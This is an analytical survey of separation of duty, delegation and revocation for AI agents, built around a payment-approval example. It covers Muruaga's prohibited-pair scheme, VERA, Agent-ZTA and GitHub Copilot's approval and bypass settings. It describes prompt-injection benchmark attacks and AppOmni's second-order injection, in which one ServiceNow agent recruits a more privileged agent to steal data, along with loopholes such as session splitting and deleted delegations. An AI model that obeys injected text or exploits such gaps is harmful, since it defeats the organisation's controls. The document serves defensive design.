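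Macaroons could at least make a comparison between paths mandatory. A caveat can require proof from another service, such as one that detects abuse. The payment service could put such a caveat in every macaroon it creates, so that each approval needs proof from a service that enforces separation of duty. Alice and her agents could not remove the caveat. However, the second service would still need a record of who prepared the payment and whose authority they used, since the macaroon for the approval does not contain this information.

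### Prohibited pairs and a shared history

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, a preprint from August 2026 by a single independent researcher, combines attenuation with a record of earlier actions. A scope has four components:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may perform, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not occur together in one session. When one party delegates to another, the system combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

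S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

It intersects the permissions, so they can only shrink, and unites the prohibited pairs, so they can only grow. For Alice's invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Component | Alice | Role of the invoice agent | Agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | Payments, invoices, bank statements | Payments, invoices | Payments, invoices |
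| Action types (A) | Read, prepare, approve | Read, prepare, send email | Read, prepare |
| Data classes (D) | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Prohibited pairs (X) | {prepare, approve} | {read, send email} | Both pairs |

The agent cannot approve payments, so the pair {prepare, approve} does not affect what it can do alone. The pair matters when another agent in the session tries to approve a payment.

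The system enforces the pairs by keeping a history of the types of action that agents have performed in the session. Before it allows an action, it checks whether the action's type forms a prohibited pair with any type in the history. It can also prohibit longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing a copy and sending the copy to a colleague. A gateway outside the language model makes these checks and stores the history, so an agent cannot bypass the checks or erase the history, whatever text the model produces.

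The session also has a delegation budget, with six limits that agents cannot raise. They cover delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing costs. Other conditions require a verified identity, an audit record and, for high-impact actions, a single-use approval for that exact action. The action must also fit the purpose the user declared at the start of the session.

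### Two theorems and their assumptions

Muruaga's theorem on blast radius, meaning the resources an agent could still affect, extends the earlier proof to include a budget. Each resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. If agent i has a damage limit bᵢ, of which uᵢ has already been used up, its blast radius is

BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ bᵢ − uᵢ}

and the theorem states that BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁. The resources in Rᵢ can only become fewer along the chain, and so can the remaining budget. The theorem assumes that the system narrows the scope at each step, charges every agent for what its predecessors have used, and gives each resource the same score throughout the chain.

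By default, each agent's limit is 70% of its delegator's. If Alice has a limit of 1 and nobody has used any of it, her agent has 0.7, the sub-agent 0.49, and the next sub-agent about 0.34. Muruaga gives a shared team document a score of 0.40, so the first two agents could change it but the third could not. Like ordinary attenuation, this reduces the damage along one chain, but it does not keep duties apart, because Alice's invoice agent and banking agent can both stay within their limits.

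The theorem on composition is more relevant to separation of duty. It assumes that:

- every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, and X contains such a pair for each outcome;
- the system decides on one action at a time;
- X stays the same throughout the session.

Under these assumptions, no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. Such a series would have to include both actions in a prohibited pair, but the system would have refused the second because the first was already in the history.

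If two sub-agents work at the same time, one could ask to prepare a payment while the other asks to approve it. The system might check both requests before it records either action, and accept both. To prevent this, it has to decide on the requests one after the other.

### What the tests measured

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 instances, 99 of which were delegation chains with a depth of 2 to 8. These chains included attempts to exceed a scope or budget and to combine prohibited actions across successive agents. The system allowed the 23 requests it should have allowed and refused the other 76.

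Most of the other instances came from three public benchmarks for attacks on agents: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo's attack tests, Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, assuming that an attacker already controlled the model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
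| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 100% | 15.0% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The prohibited pairs worked best against data theft, where an agent typically has to read something and then send it elsewhere. They were less useful against direct harm, which may take only one permitted action. The results also depended on a complete list of pairs. When Muruaga removed a single pair, the success rate of data theft attacks in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

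The protection made agents complete fewer of their users' tasks. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack in AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

These tests mostly concern prompt injection. They measure whether an attacker can get an agent to do something harmful, not whether two independent people took part in a task. The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed some of the attacks. The AgentDojo cases count twice towards the total because the usefulness tests and the attack tests draw on the same set. In a comparison on AgentDojo, Progent, an existing tool for restricting what agents can do, also stopped all the attacks when it used policies written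 by hand, and it completed about as many tasks.

### Prohibited pairs and the payment

Suppose the company prohibits the pair {prepare, approve}. Alice starts a session in which her invoice agent prepares payment 17 and her banking agent tries to approve it. The system refuses the approval because the history belongs to the session, so both agents share it. The theorem's assumption that actions are decided one at a time explicitly covers sub-agents that work concurrently. Muruaga defines a principal chain as a single line from one human to the last agent, and does not describe a separate structure for agents that share a delegator. This arrangement is also not in the list of tested chains, so the evidence for the refusal is the design rather than an experiment.

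Muruaga tested session splitting, the loophole that lets Alice give each agent its own session, and the system allowed it by design. Of the 24 attack variants aimed at a prohibited outcome, only session splitting succeeded.

F can also perform both steps if Alice and Carol each start a session. Each chain begins with one human, so separate sessions are the natural arrangement when two people make requests. F's preparation then appears in the history of Alice's session and its approval in the history of Carol's.

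Within one session, by contrast, the rule blocks people who have done nothing wrong. If Alice prepares a payment and Carol approves it, the system refuses the approval, because X contains the types of action but not who took them. Carol's approval of the exact payment would not change this, because an action must meet all the conditions and this one still forms a prohibited pair. The history does not distinguish between payments either, so if Carol approves payment 17, she cannot prepare payment 18 in the same session.

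| What happens | Prohibited pair | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's two agents prepare and approve a payment in one session | Refuses | Refuse |
| Alice's two agents do so in separate sessions | Accepts | Refuse |
| F prepares for Alice and approves for Carol in separate sessions | Accepts | Refuse, if it wants a second reader |
| Alice prepares a payment and Carol approves it in one session | Refuses | Accept |
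| Carol approves one payment and prepares another in one session | Refuses | Accept |

The user who starts a session can also get around the rule, because that user declares the session's purpose. Muruaga lets the declaration override a prohibited pair if it explicitly authorises both types of action. The system fixes these exceptions before the session starts, so a malicious instruction in an invoice cannot add one. But if Alice starts the session, she could declare that its purpose is to prepare and approve payment 17. A company that uses such exceptions would have to stop users from applying them to separation-of-duty rules. Muruaga does not allow exceptions to longer prohibited sequences.

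Muruaga leaves keeping a history across sessions to future work. Such a history would catch Alice when she splits her work between two sessions. Without further changes, though, it would also stop the company's payments, because once anyone had prepared a payment, the system would refuse all later approvals, regardless of who asked or which payment it was for. The history would also have to record which payment each step was for and which people and agents were behind it, so that the system could refuse Alice's banking agent and still let Carol approve the payment.

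## Revoking delegated authority, from people to sub-agents

The company also needs a way to take authority back, for example when Alice returns from sick leave or discovers that Bob has misused her role. Early delegation models had to specify who may revoke a delegation and what happens to people further down the chain. The same questions arise when the delegatee is an agent that has started sub-agents.

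### Who may end a delegation

Barka and Sandhu considered three ways to end a delegation, and named advantages and costs for each:

| How the delegation ends | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| It expires after a set time | It ends automatically, and nobody has to track who delegated the role | The delegatee can do harm until the time runs out, and the delegator may set too long or too short a time |
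| Any original member of the role revokes it | Whoever notices misconduct can stop it at once | Original members may disagree about whether to revoke |
| Only the delegator revokes it | Revocation is more controlled, and original members cannot interfere with each other's delegations | The system has to record who delegated the role, and misconduct can continue for a long time |

In RBDM0, a delegation expires after a set time, but any original member of the role can revoke it sooner, because Barka and Sandhu did not consider a time limit secure enough by itself. Suppose Alice is in hospital and has delegated her Treasurer role to Bob for three days. If Carol, another original member, sees him preparing a suspicious payment on the first day, she can remove him from the role immediately. If only Alice could revoke the delegation, Carol would have to reach her first.

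Tying revocation to the delegator also raises questions about what each delegation depends on. Alice might lose the Treasurer role herself, or Bob might stop being a Clerk, the role that made him eligible. He might also have received the Treasurer role from both Alice and Carol. Barka and Sandhu listed these complications without resolving them, along with cascading revocation, which also takes the role from everyone who received it through the delegatee. They called cascading revocation "an awkward thing to deal with".

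RDM2000 allows both cascading and noncascading revocation. If John in the police example removes Cathy with a cascading revocation, Mark and Lewis lose the roles she gave them. A noncascading revocation lets them keep those roles but leaves a gap in the delegation tree where Cathy was. Zhang and colleagues suggested that John take her place, so that the system records him as the person who delegated to Mark and Lewis.

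### Eight kinds of revocation

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the ways in which people can revoke permissions they have granted each other. The classification draws on database management systems. As Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, summarise it, it has three dimensions:

- Propagation: a local revocation affects only the direct recipient. A global revocation also affects everyone who received the permission through that recipient.
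- Dominance: a weak revocation leaves permissions that the recipient has from other people. A strong revocation removes those too, provided that the people who granted them depend on the revoker.
- Resilience: a delete removes the grant, but someone else can grant the permission again. A negative revocation adds a prohibition that overrules both existing and new grants until someone lifts it.

With two options in each dimension, there are eight schemes. The best choice depends on the reason for the revocation. Cramer and Casini point out that it makes sense to keep the permissions an employee granted to others if the employee moves to another job, but to remove them all if the employee abused those permissions.

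For example, suppose Alice is the only original Treasurer, and everyone who delegates the role keeps it. The delegations are:

- Alice → Carol
- Alice → Bob
- Carol → Bob
- Bob → Dan

Alice now revokes the role from Bob. The result depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local delete | Keeps the role through Carol | Keeps it |
| Weak global delete | Keeps the role through Carol | Keeps it |
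| Strong local delete | Loses it, but Carol can delegate it to him again | Keeps it |
| Strong global delete | Loses it, but Carol can delegate it to him again | Loses it |
| Strong local negative | Loses it, and Carol cannot restore it | Keeps it |
| Strong global negative | Loses it, and Carol cannot restore it | Loses it |
| Weak local negative | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weak global negative | Unclear | Unclear |

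The two weak deletes have the same result because Bob still has the role from Carol. Without her delegation, he would lose it under either delete, and Dan would keep it only after a local one. The strong deletes also remove Carol's delegation because she got her role from Alice. If an administrator had made Carol a Treasurer, even a strong delete by Alice would leave Bob with the role.

Cramer and Casini consider weak negative revocation contradictory, because a weak revocation should leave Carol's delegation in force and a negative one should overrule it. They also found that the result of a strong global delete can depend on timing. Suppose Alice has delegated the role to Bob and Dan, and Bob is about to delegate it to Dan too. If Alice revokes Bob's role before he does so, Dan is unaffected, but if she revokes it afterward, Dan loses even the role that she gave him.

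Deletion can also make a bad revocation hard to reverse. If Alice lets Carol make strong revocations and Carol maliciously deletes Bob's role, taking that power away from Carol does not restore Bob's role, because the system no longer has a record of Alice's delegation to him. Cramer and Casini therefore base all strong revocations on prohibitions, which leave the original delegation on record. But prohibitions can be slow to evaluate. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and Lapauw, 2016) showed that one form of resilient revocation is unlikely to have a fast method that works in all cases.

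In RDM2000, "strong" has a different meaning, which concerns the role hierarchy. If Bob has received both the Treasurer and Finance Director roles by delegation, a weak revocation of Treasurer has little effect because he still inherits its permissions through Finance Director. A strong revocation removes both roles, but it may have no effect if the revoker is not allowed to remove Finance Director, the senior role.

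### Sub-agents that outlive their parents

Suppose Alice's agent X starts a sub-agent Z to prepare payments. Z runs as a separate program and has its own token. If the company finds a fault in X and terminates it, Z can continue to prepare payments unless the system that runs the agents also stops Z or cancels its token. If Z continues, terminating X has worked like a local revocation, even if the company wanted a global one.

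Zhou and Zhang describe a milder form of the problem, in which a delegated agent continues after its parent has changed its plan. An orphaned sub-agent also has no parent to check or use its results. When John took over from Cathy, he could ask Mark and Lewis what they were working on. For someone to take over from X, the company would need a record showing that Z exists and what X had asked it to do.

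A token can also outlast the permission behind it. Suppose Z's token is valid for 60 minutes, and the payment service checks only its signature and expiry time. If an administrator removes Alice from the Treasurer role five minutes after the authorization server issues the token, Z can use it for another 55 minutes.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest that designers plan for a certain number of operations under outdated authority:

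v · (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate at which agents perform operations, TTL is the lifetime of a token and δ is the delay before news of a revocation arrives. With two operations a minute, a 60-minute token and a delay of five minutes, the company should allow for 130 such operations. A five-minute token would reduce this to 20, but agents would have to renew their tokens much more often. Barka and Sandhu's difficulty in choosing a duration therefore also applies to agents, which can do far more than Bob in an hour.

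### Checking authority at every step

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to cascade a revocation. In the eager approach, when John removes Cathy, the system searches all the delegation paths and immediately removes Mark and Lewis as well. The researchers considered this difficult in a distributed system because of the computation it requires. In the lazy approach, the system removes only Cathy. When Mark next tries to activate his role, the system checks every membership in his path, finds that Cathy's is no longer valid, and refuses the activation.

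The lazy approach would work for an orphaned sub-agent, because the company could revoke X's authority without first finding Z. But a check at activation does not by itself end an open session, and an agent may work in one session for hours. Authorization at every step repeats the check for each request, so even if Z still had a valid token, the service would refuse its next payment because the path through X is no longer valid.

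These repeated checks can also cover facts that change during the work. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the permitted purchase for one agent before that agent buys anything, which leaves none for the other.

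The service needs up-to-date records to make these decisions, and a revocation has no effect until it appears in them. Checking every step enforces separation of duty only if each check also covers the earlier steps.

### A shared agent with two sources of authority

F, the finance department's shared agent, can receive authority from both Alice and Carol. If Alice withdraws her delegation, the system must determine whether F may continue. In VERA (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents), Liu and colleagues propose that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a root, a starting point that the service trusts.

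They represent the delegations as a directed graph G without cycles, in which each edge is one delegation. If someone revokes edge e, the agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach(G) is the set of agents that one can reach from a root, and the backslash removes one set from another. T therefore contains the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none afterwards. If F has passed its authority to Z, both keep it when Alice withdraws her delegation, because the path through Carol remains. The result resembles a weak global delete.

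Simpler methods can remove too many agents or too few. A method that assumes each agent has a single parent would remove F and Z as soon as Alice withdrew. One that follows delegations only within one organisation could miss a sub-agent at another company, even if that agent's only authority came through the revoked delegation.

The system also has to process simultaneous revocations together. If Alice and Carol both withdraw their delegations, F should lose its authority. But if the system checks each revocation separately, with the other delegation still in place, F has another path both times, and combining the two results removes nobody. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of revocations they tried on random graphs.

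The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. In 320 tests, a revocation left a shared agent with another parent. VERA's rule preserved the agent every time, while the single-parent method always removed it. In 880 other tests, some of the agents that should have lost authority were in another organisation, and the method limited to one organisation missed agents in every test. These results follow largely from the definitions. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the results do not show how often such revocations occur in practice.

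VERA lets a service check a revocation from signed records without contacting a central server. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds. Checking the proof took about 464 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. The service does this work when it receives a revocation, not at every request. VERA does not deliver revocations, so a service that has not received one may continue to accept the revoked agent's requests.

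VERA's rule treats the paths as alternatives, which works if either Treasurer alone may authorise F. But suppose the company requires both Alice and Carol to agree before F can receive the Treasurer role. If Alice withdraws, F should lose the role, but under VERA's rule it would keep it through Carol. Liu and colleagues state that policies requiring several approvals need a different rule. If someone has stolen F's key, the company should revoke all of F's authority, however many people delegated to it.

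### Warnings that travel along the chain

The company sometimes has reason to distrust an agent before anyone revokes its authority. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a way for a security warning about one agent to restrict others in the same chain. Its model passes on changes in security state, such as a report that someone has compromised an agent, but leaves the delegations and credentials unchanged.

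It distinguishes the authority that agent i received through a path π, written Dᵢ^π, from the authority it may use at time t in context c, written Eᵢ^π(t, c). The usable authority can shrink after a warning and recover later, but it can never exceed what the agent received:

Eᵢ^π(t, c) ⊆ Dᵢ^π

In Khan and Syed's example, a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write a resource. A monitor then reports that A has degraded. If the policy treats A's condition as relevant to writing but not to reading, C can still read but can no longer write, even though its token and original permissions have not changed.

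Warnings can also travel up the delegation chain. If C reads a malicious document, the system may reassess what B and A can do in that branch of the work. It can restrict the branch to certain operations, or put it in a "jail" mode that blocks all sensitive ones. B can continue unrelated work, because a warning about C does not mean B is compromised.

In Khan and Syed's model, a component outside the language model decides each request separately, using the specific delegation path that supports it. An agent cannot switch to another path to avoid a restriction. If a required security report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request, which is safer but can block legitimate work when reports arrive late. The system also relies on other software to detect a compromise. Khan and Syed give worked examples and logical arguments but no experiments.

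Restricting only the affected branch can be insufficient when two branches contribute to the same payment. Suppose Alice has delegated preparation to X and approval to Y, and X reads an invoice with malicious instructions. A warning about X can restrict X, its sub-agents and the work that depends on them in that branch. Y is in a different branch, so the warning would not by itself prevent Y from approving the payment that X prepared. The company would have to attach the warning to the payment as well.

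### Steps that are already complete

Revoking a role does not undo what someone has already done with it. If Bob prepares a payment with Alice's role and she then revokes the role, the payment is still waiting for approval. This may be what the company wants if Alice has returned to work. If she revoked the role because Bob was dishonest, someone should examine the payment before Carol receives it for approval. A global revocation would not cancel the payment either, because it only removes authority from people and agents.

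Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. If an agent has not yet sent a request, the system can refuse it. Once the request has been sent, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel it, so the company has to ask the service carrying it out to cancel it. Nobody can recall information that has already reached another person.

Sometimes the company does not know whether a step is complete. Suppose Y sends an approval, receives no reply, and then loses its authority. The revocation stops Y from trying again, but the payment service may already have approved the payment. If the company assumes the approval failed and asks Carol to approve a replacement, it could pay twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record, with its outcome marked as unknown, until the service confirms what happened.

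### Deleted delegations

Revocation can also hide a conflict if the system deletes the record of the delegation. Cramer and Casini quote Hagström and colleagues, who describe a kind of revocation after which "no trace remains" of the original authorization. RBDM0 likewise lists only current delegated memberships, so once Bob loses the Treasurer role, the list has no record that he held it.

Suppose the payment service uses the whole-chain rule, which refuses an approval if the same person or agent was behind both steps. To save space, it records only the performer of each step and looks up the rest of the chain in the current delegations. Alice delegates preparation to X, which prepares payment 17. She then revokes that delegation and delegates approval to Y. When Y tries to approve the payment, the result depends on whether the system has kept the old delegation:

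| | System keeps the old delegation | System deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain behind the preparation | Alice, X | X |
| Chain behind the approval | Alice, Y | Alice, Y |
| In both chains | Alice | Nobody |
| Result | Refuses | Accepts |

Alice has used her authority for both steps, but after the deletion the two steps appear unrelated. Like alternating between conflicting roles, this gets around a check that considers only the current state. A negative revocation would keep the old delegation on record as inactive, so the service could still find Alice if it also searched inactive delegations.

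Noncascading revocation can remove someone from the recorded delegation chain without ending the delegations they made. Suppose Alice delegates the Treasurer role to Bob, who passes it to Dan, and Dan prepares a payment. Alice then removes Bob and takes over his delegation to Dan, so the current records show that Dan received the role directly from her. If Carol later delegates her own role to Bob, he can approve Dan's payment. The service finds Alice and Dan behind the preparation and Carol and Bob behind the approval, because the current records no longer show that Bob chose Dan.

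A log of past delegations would help, and the RDM2000 prototype kept one. VERA has a signed log of revocations, and a service that has seen one version can detect if someone later shortens or replaces it. But if F had authority from both Alice and Carol when it prepared a payment, a list of delegations and their dates does not show whose authority it used. The payment service therefore has to save the full delegation chain with the payment when F prepares it.

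## What deployed systems and tests show

GitHub, where companies store and develop software, already applies separation of duty to the person behind an agent. Developers propose a change by opening a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone then merges it into the main code. A company can require one or more approvals before the merge. Developers cannot approve their own pull requests, so when a company requires approval, each change involves at least two people, as each payment does.

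Suppose Alice and Carol are developers at a company that requires one approval for each pull request.

### Asking an agent for a change

Alice can ask Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent) to write a change and open the pull request. GitHub explains in *Review output from Copilot* that her approval then does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve the change. A check that compared only performers would let Alice approve it, because Copilot performed the writing step. GitHub compares the instructor of one step with the performer of the other. A payment service would need a similar comparison to stop Alice from asking agent P to approve her own payment.

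GitHub has widened the rule. In July 2025, the rule applied to pull requests that a user started by assigning an issue, such as a bug report, to Copilot. By May 2026, GitHub described it as covering any pull request that a user asks Copilot to create.

GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit, or saved change, that Copilot cloud agent makes, and the developer who requested the work as the co-author. Each commit also has a signature and a link to the agent's session log. When Copilot reviews a change that the agent wrote, GitHub first tries to bill the human co-author.

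The agent has far fewer permissions than Alice. It can add code to only one branch (a separate line of work), and it cannot approve or merge anything. Only people with write access to the repository (the project's store of code) can start it. These details come from GitHub's documentation, which describes how the product should behave, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Instructions from someone else

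The rule covers the person who asked for the pull request, but other people can instruct the agent later. Suppose Carol reviews the change Alice requested and asks Copilot in a comment to rewrite half of it. By default, Copilot adds the new code to the same pull request. If Carol then approves it, she is approving code she asked for, and GitHub's description of the rule does not clearly prohibit this.

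Companies can also require an approval from someone other than the last person to add code. But if GitHub treats Copilot rather than Carol as the last to add code, Carol's approval still counts.

Automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, raise a similar problem. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, so that person cannot approve them. Suppose Carol creates an automation that responds to new issues, and Alice opens an issue requesting a change. The rule stops Carol, who may not know about the change, from approving the pull request, but it does not stop Alice, whose issue started the work.

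One automation can also trigger another by opening an issue or a pull request. If Carol created the first automation and Alice the second, the final pull request belongs to Alice. Carol could then approve it, even though her automation started the chain. GitHub has a separate safeguard for such chains, which requires a person to approve the change before certain automated jobs run on it.

### Settings that weaken the rule

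GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that requiring approvals is optional. Administrators can also let chosen users, teams or apps bypass a ruleset, a group of rules for part of a repository. If Alice may bypass the ruleset that requires approvals, she can merge Copilot's change without Carol's approval. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) made such exceptions easier to create by letting administrators name a single user instead of setting up a team or role for one person.

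A user with an ordinary bypass of GitHub's rules has to override them deliberately, and the audit records show this prominently. In September 2025, GitHub introduced a second kind of bypass that skips the rules silently (*New ruleset bypass type*, 2025). GitHub intended it for trusted programs that make many changes, such as those that move repositories. An auditor who searches only for deliberate overrides could miss changes made under this exemption.

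Copilot can also be on the bypass list. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025), the agent could not sign commits at the time, so GitHub disabled it wherever a ruleset required signatures, unless a company exempted it. GitHub now signs the agent's commits, but companies that exempted it for this reason may never have removed the exemption. For separation of duty, an exemption for Copilot matters less than one for Alice, because Copilot still cannot merge.

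Another setting applies to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they do not run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. Alice needs write access to use Copilot, so she can click the button herself without a second person reviewing the code.

Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove even this step so that developers get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or obtain secrets. If it does, the code could do harm before Carol has seen the pull request.

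### An agent as the second reviewer

GitHub faced a simpler version of this problem before it had coding agents. In January 2022, a developer could write a change and use GitHub Actions to approve it, without anyone else reviewing it. GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but continued to count such approvals by default to avoid disrupting companies that relied on them.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that its reviewing agent could submit approvals that count towards the required number. According to GitHub, such an approval satisfies that requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". Administrators have to turn this on, and can limit it to certain files. GitHub cancels the approval if anyone adds code afterwards.

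Alice could therefore write a change, ask Copilot to review it, and merge it without involving another person. This is the same arrangement as when Alice prepares the payment and P approves it.

Alice can also influence the review. Copilot takes some of its instructions from files in the repository, and it uses the versions in the branch under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets Alice write both the change and some of the instructions for reviewing it. Even if an administrator has Copilot review every pull request automatically, these instructions still come from her branch. It would be safer to prevent Copilot from approving changes to the instruction files and to require approval from a particular team of people.

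Copilot code review skips dependency files such as package.json, which lists the outside software a project uses, so Copilot's approval does not show that anyone has checked a new dependency. GitHub advises users to add a human review because Copilot can miss problems.

The reviewer may also be a weak check on Copilot's own code. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub still requires a person to review and merge the agent's pull requests, but that person could be Alice if Copilot's approval is enough to meet the required number of approvals. By default, the coding agent has already run Copilot code review on its changes and tried to fix the problems found. Any mistake that remains may therefore have already got past the same reviewer. In terms of the earlier calculation for two agents that check the same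 invoice, the two reviews' failures are likely to be correlated.

The table compares GitHub's rule with the whole-chain rule, counting instructors as part of the chain.

| How the change came about | Who approves it | GitHub's rule | Whole-chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks Copilot to write it | Alice | Does not count | Refuses |
| Alice asks Copilot to write it, and Carol asks for corrections | Carol | Appears to count | Refuses |
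| Carol's automation writes it after Alice opens an issue | Alice | Appears to count | Refuses |
| Alice writes it and asks Copilot for a review | Copilot | Counts if enabled | Refuses |

The second row shows a drawback of the whole-chain rule. Reviewers often ask for corrections, and few companies would want to find a new reviewer each time. With a human author, Carol's comments would not disqualify her, because the author decides how to respond to them. A company that wants to treat Copilot the same way could let Carol request small corrections but require another approval if she asks for substantial new code.

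### One agent recruits another

In 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how one agent could use another's access in Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow. An attacker can exploit the agents' ability to discover each other and work together through a second-order prompt injection, in which malicious text leads one agent to bring in another. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, an agent with few privileges could recruit one with more and use it to steal data. The Hacker News (2025) adds that attackers could also change records and increase their own privileges.

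AppOmni traced the problem to the platform's configuration, including the choice of language model and a default that places agents in the same team. The attack could work even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's chief of SaaS security research, told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but is expected under certain default settings. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection in Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025).

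Giving the first agent fewer permissions would not solve this problem, since it can ask a second agent to do what its own permissions don't allow. Attenuation does not help either if the second agent uses its own permissions, because the first agent has not delegated any authority. Tallam's rule lets the last agent use only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. This would prevent the theft as long as the system counts the first agent as part of the chain.

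AppOmni recommends that companies isolate agents' duties, monitor the agents, have people supervise their actions, and disable the setting that lets agents override this supervision. Isolation would prevent the agent that prepares the payment from finding or contacting the agent that approves it. Supervision would help only if the person who confirms the approving agent's actions did not also start the preparing agent.

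### Testing the separation

In a test Jing published in September 2026, a system with four separate roles and an operating-system sandbox reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The test did not cover collusion between agents, which matters because agents that a company believes are separate may be able to contact each other, as in Now Assist.

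Collusion between agents is also different from misuse by their owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines how groups of agents fail and points to gaps in the evidence. It excludes cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, as Alice would if she used two agents to approve her own payment. The agents would not have to collude, since each could follow her instructions.

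A test can also miss a weakness that nobody happens to exploit during it. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agents do. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trial payments, and no agent approves a payment that its owner prepared. This is reassuring about the agents' usual behaviour, but their permissions might still allow such an approval.

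Wang and colleagues' game tests for this kind of weakness, because the adversary wins if any permitted sequence of delegations and steps completes the payment. To test a system with agents, the adversary would need extra moves, such as starting new agents, opening separate sessions and writing text that an agent will read. The company could then find out whether Alice can complete a payment alone, even if no one has tried.
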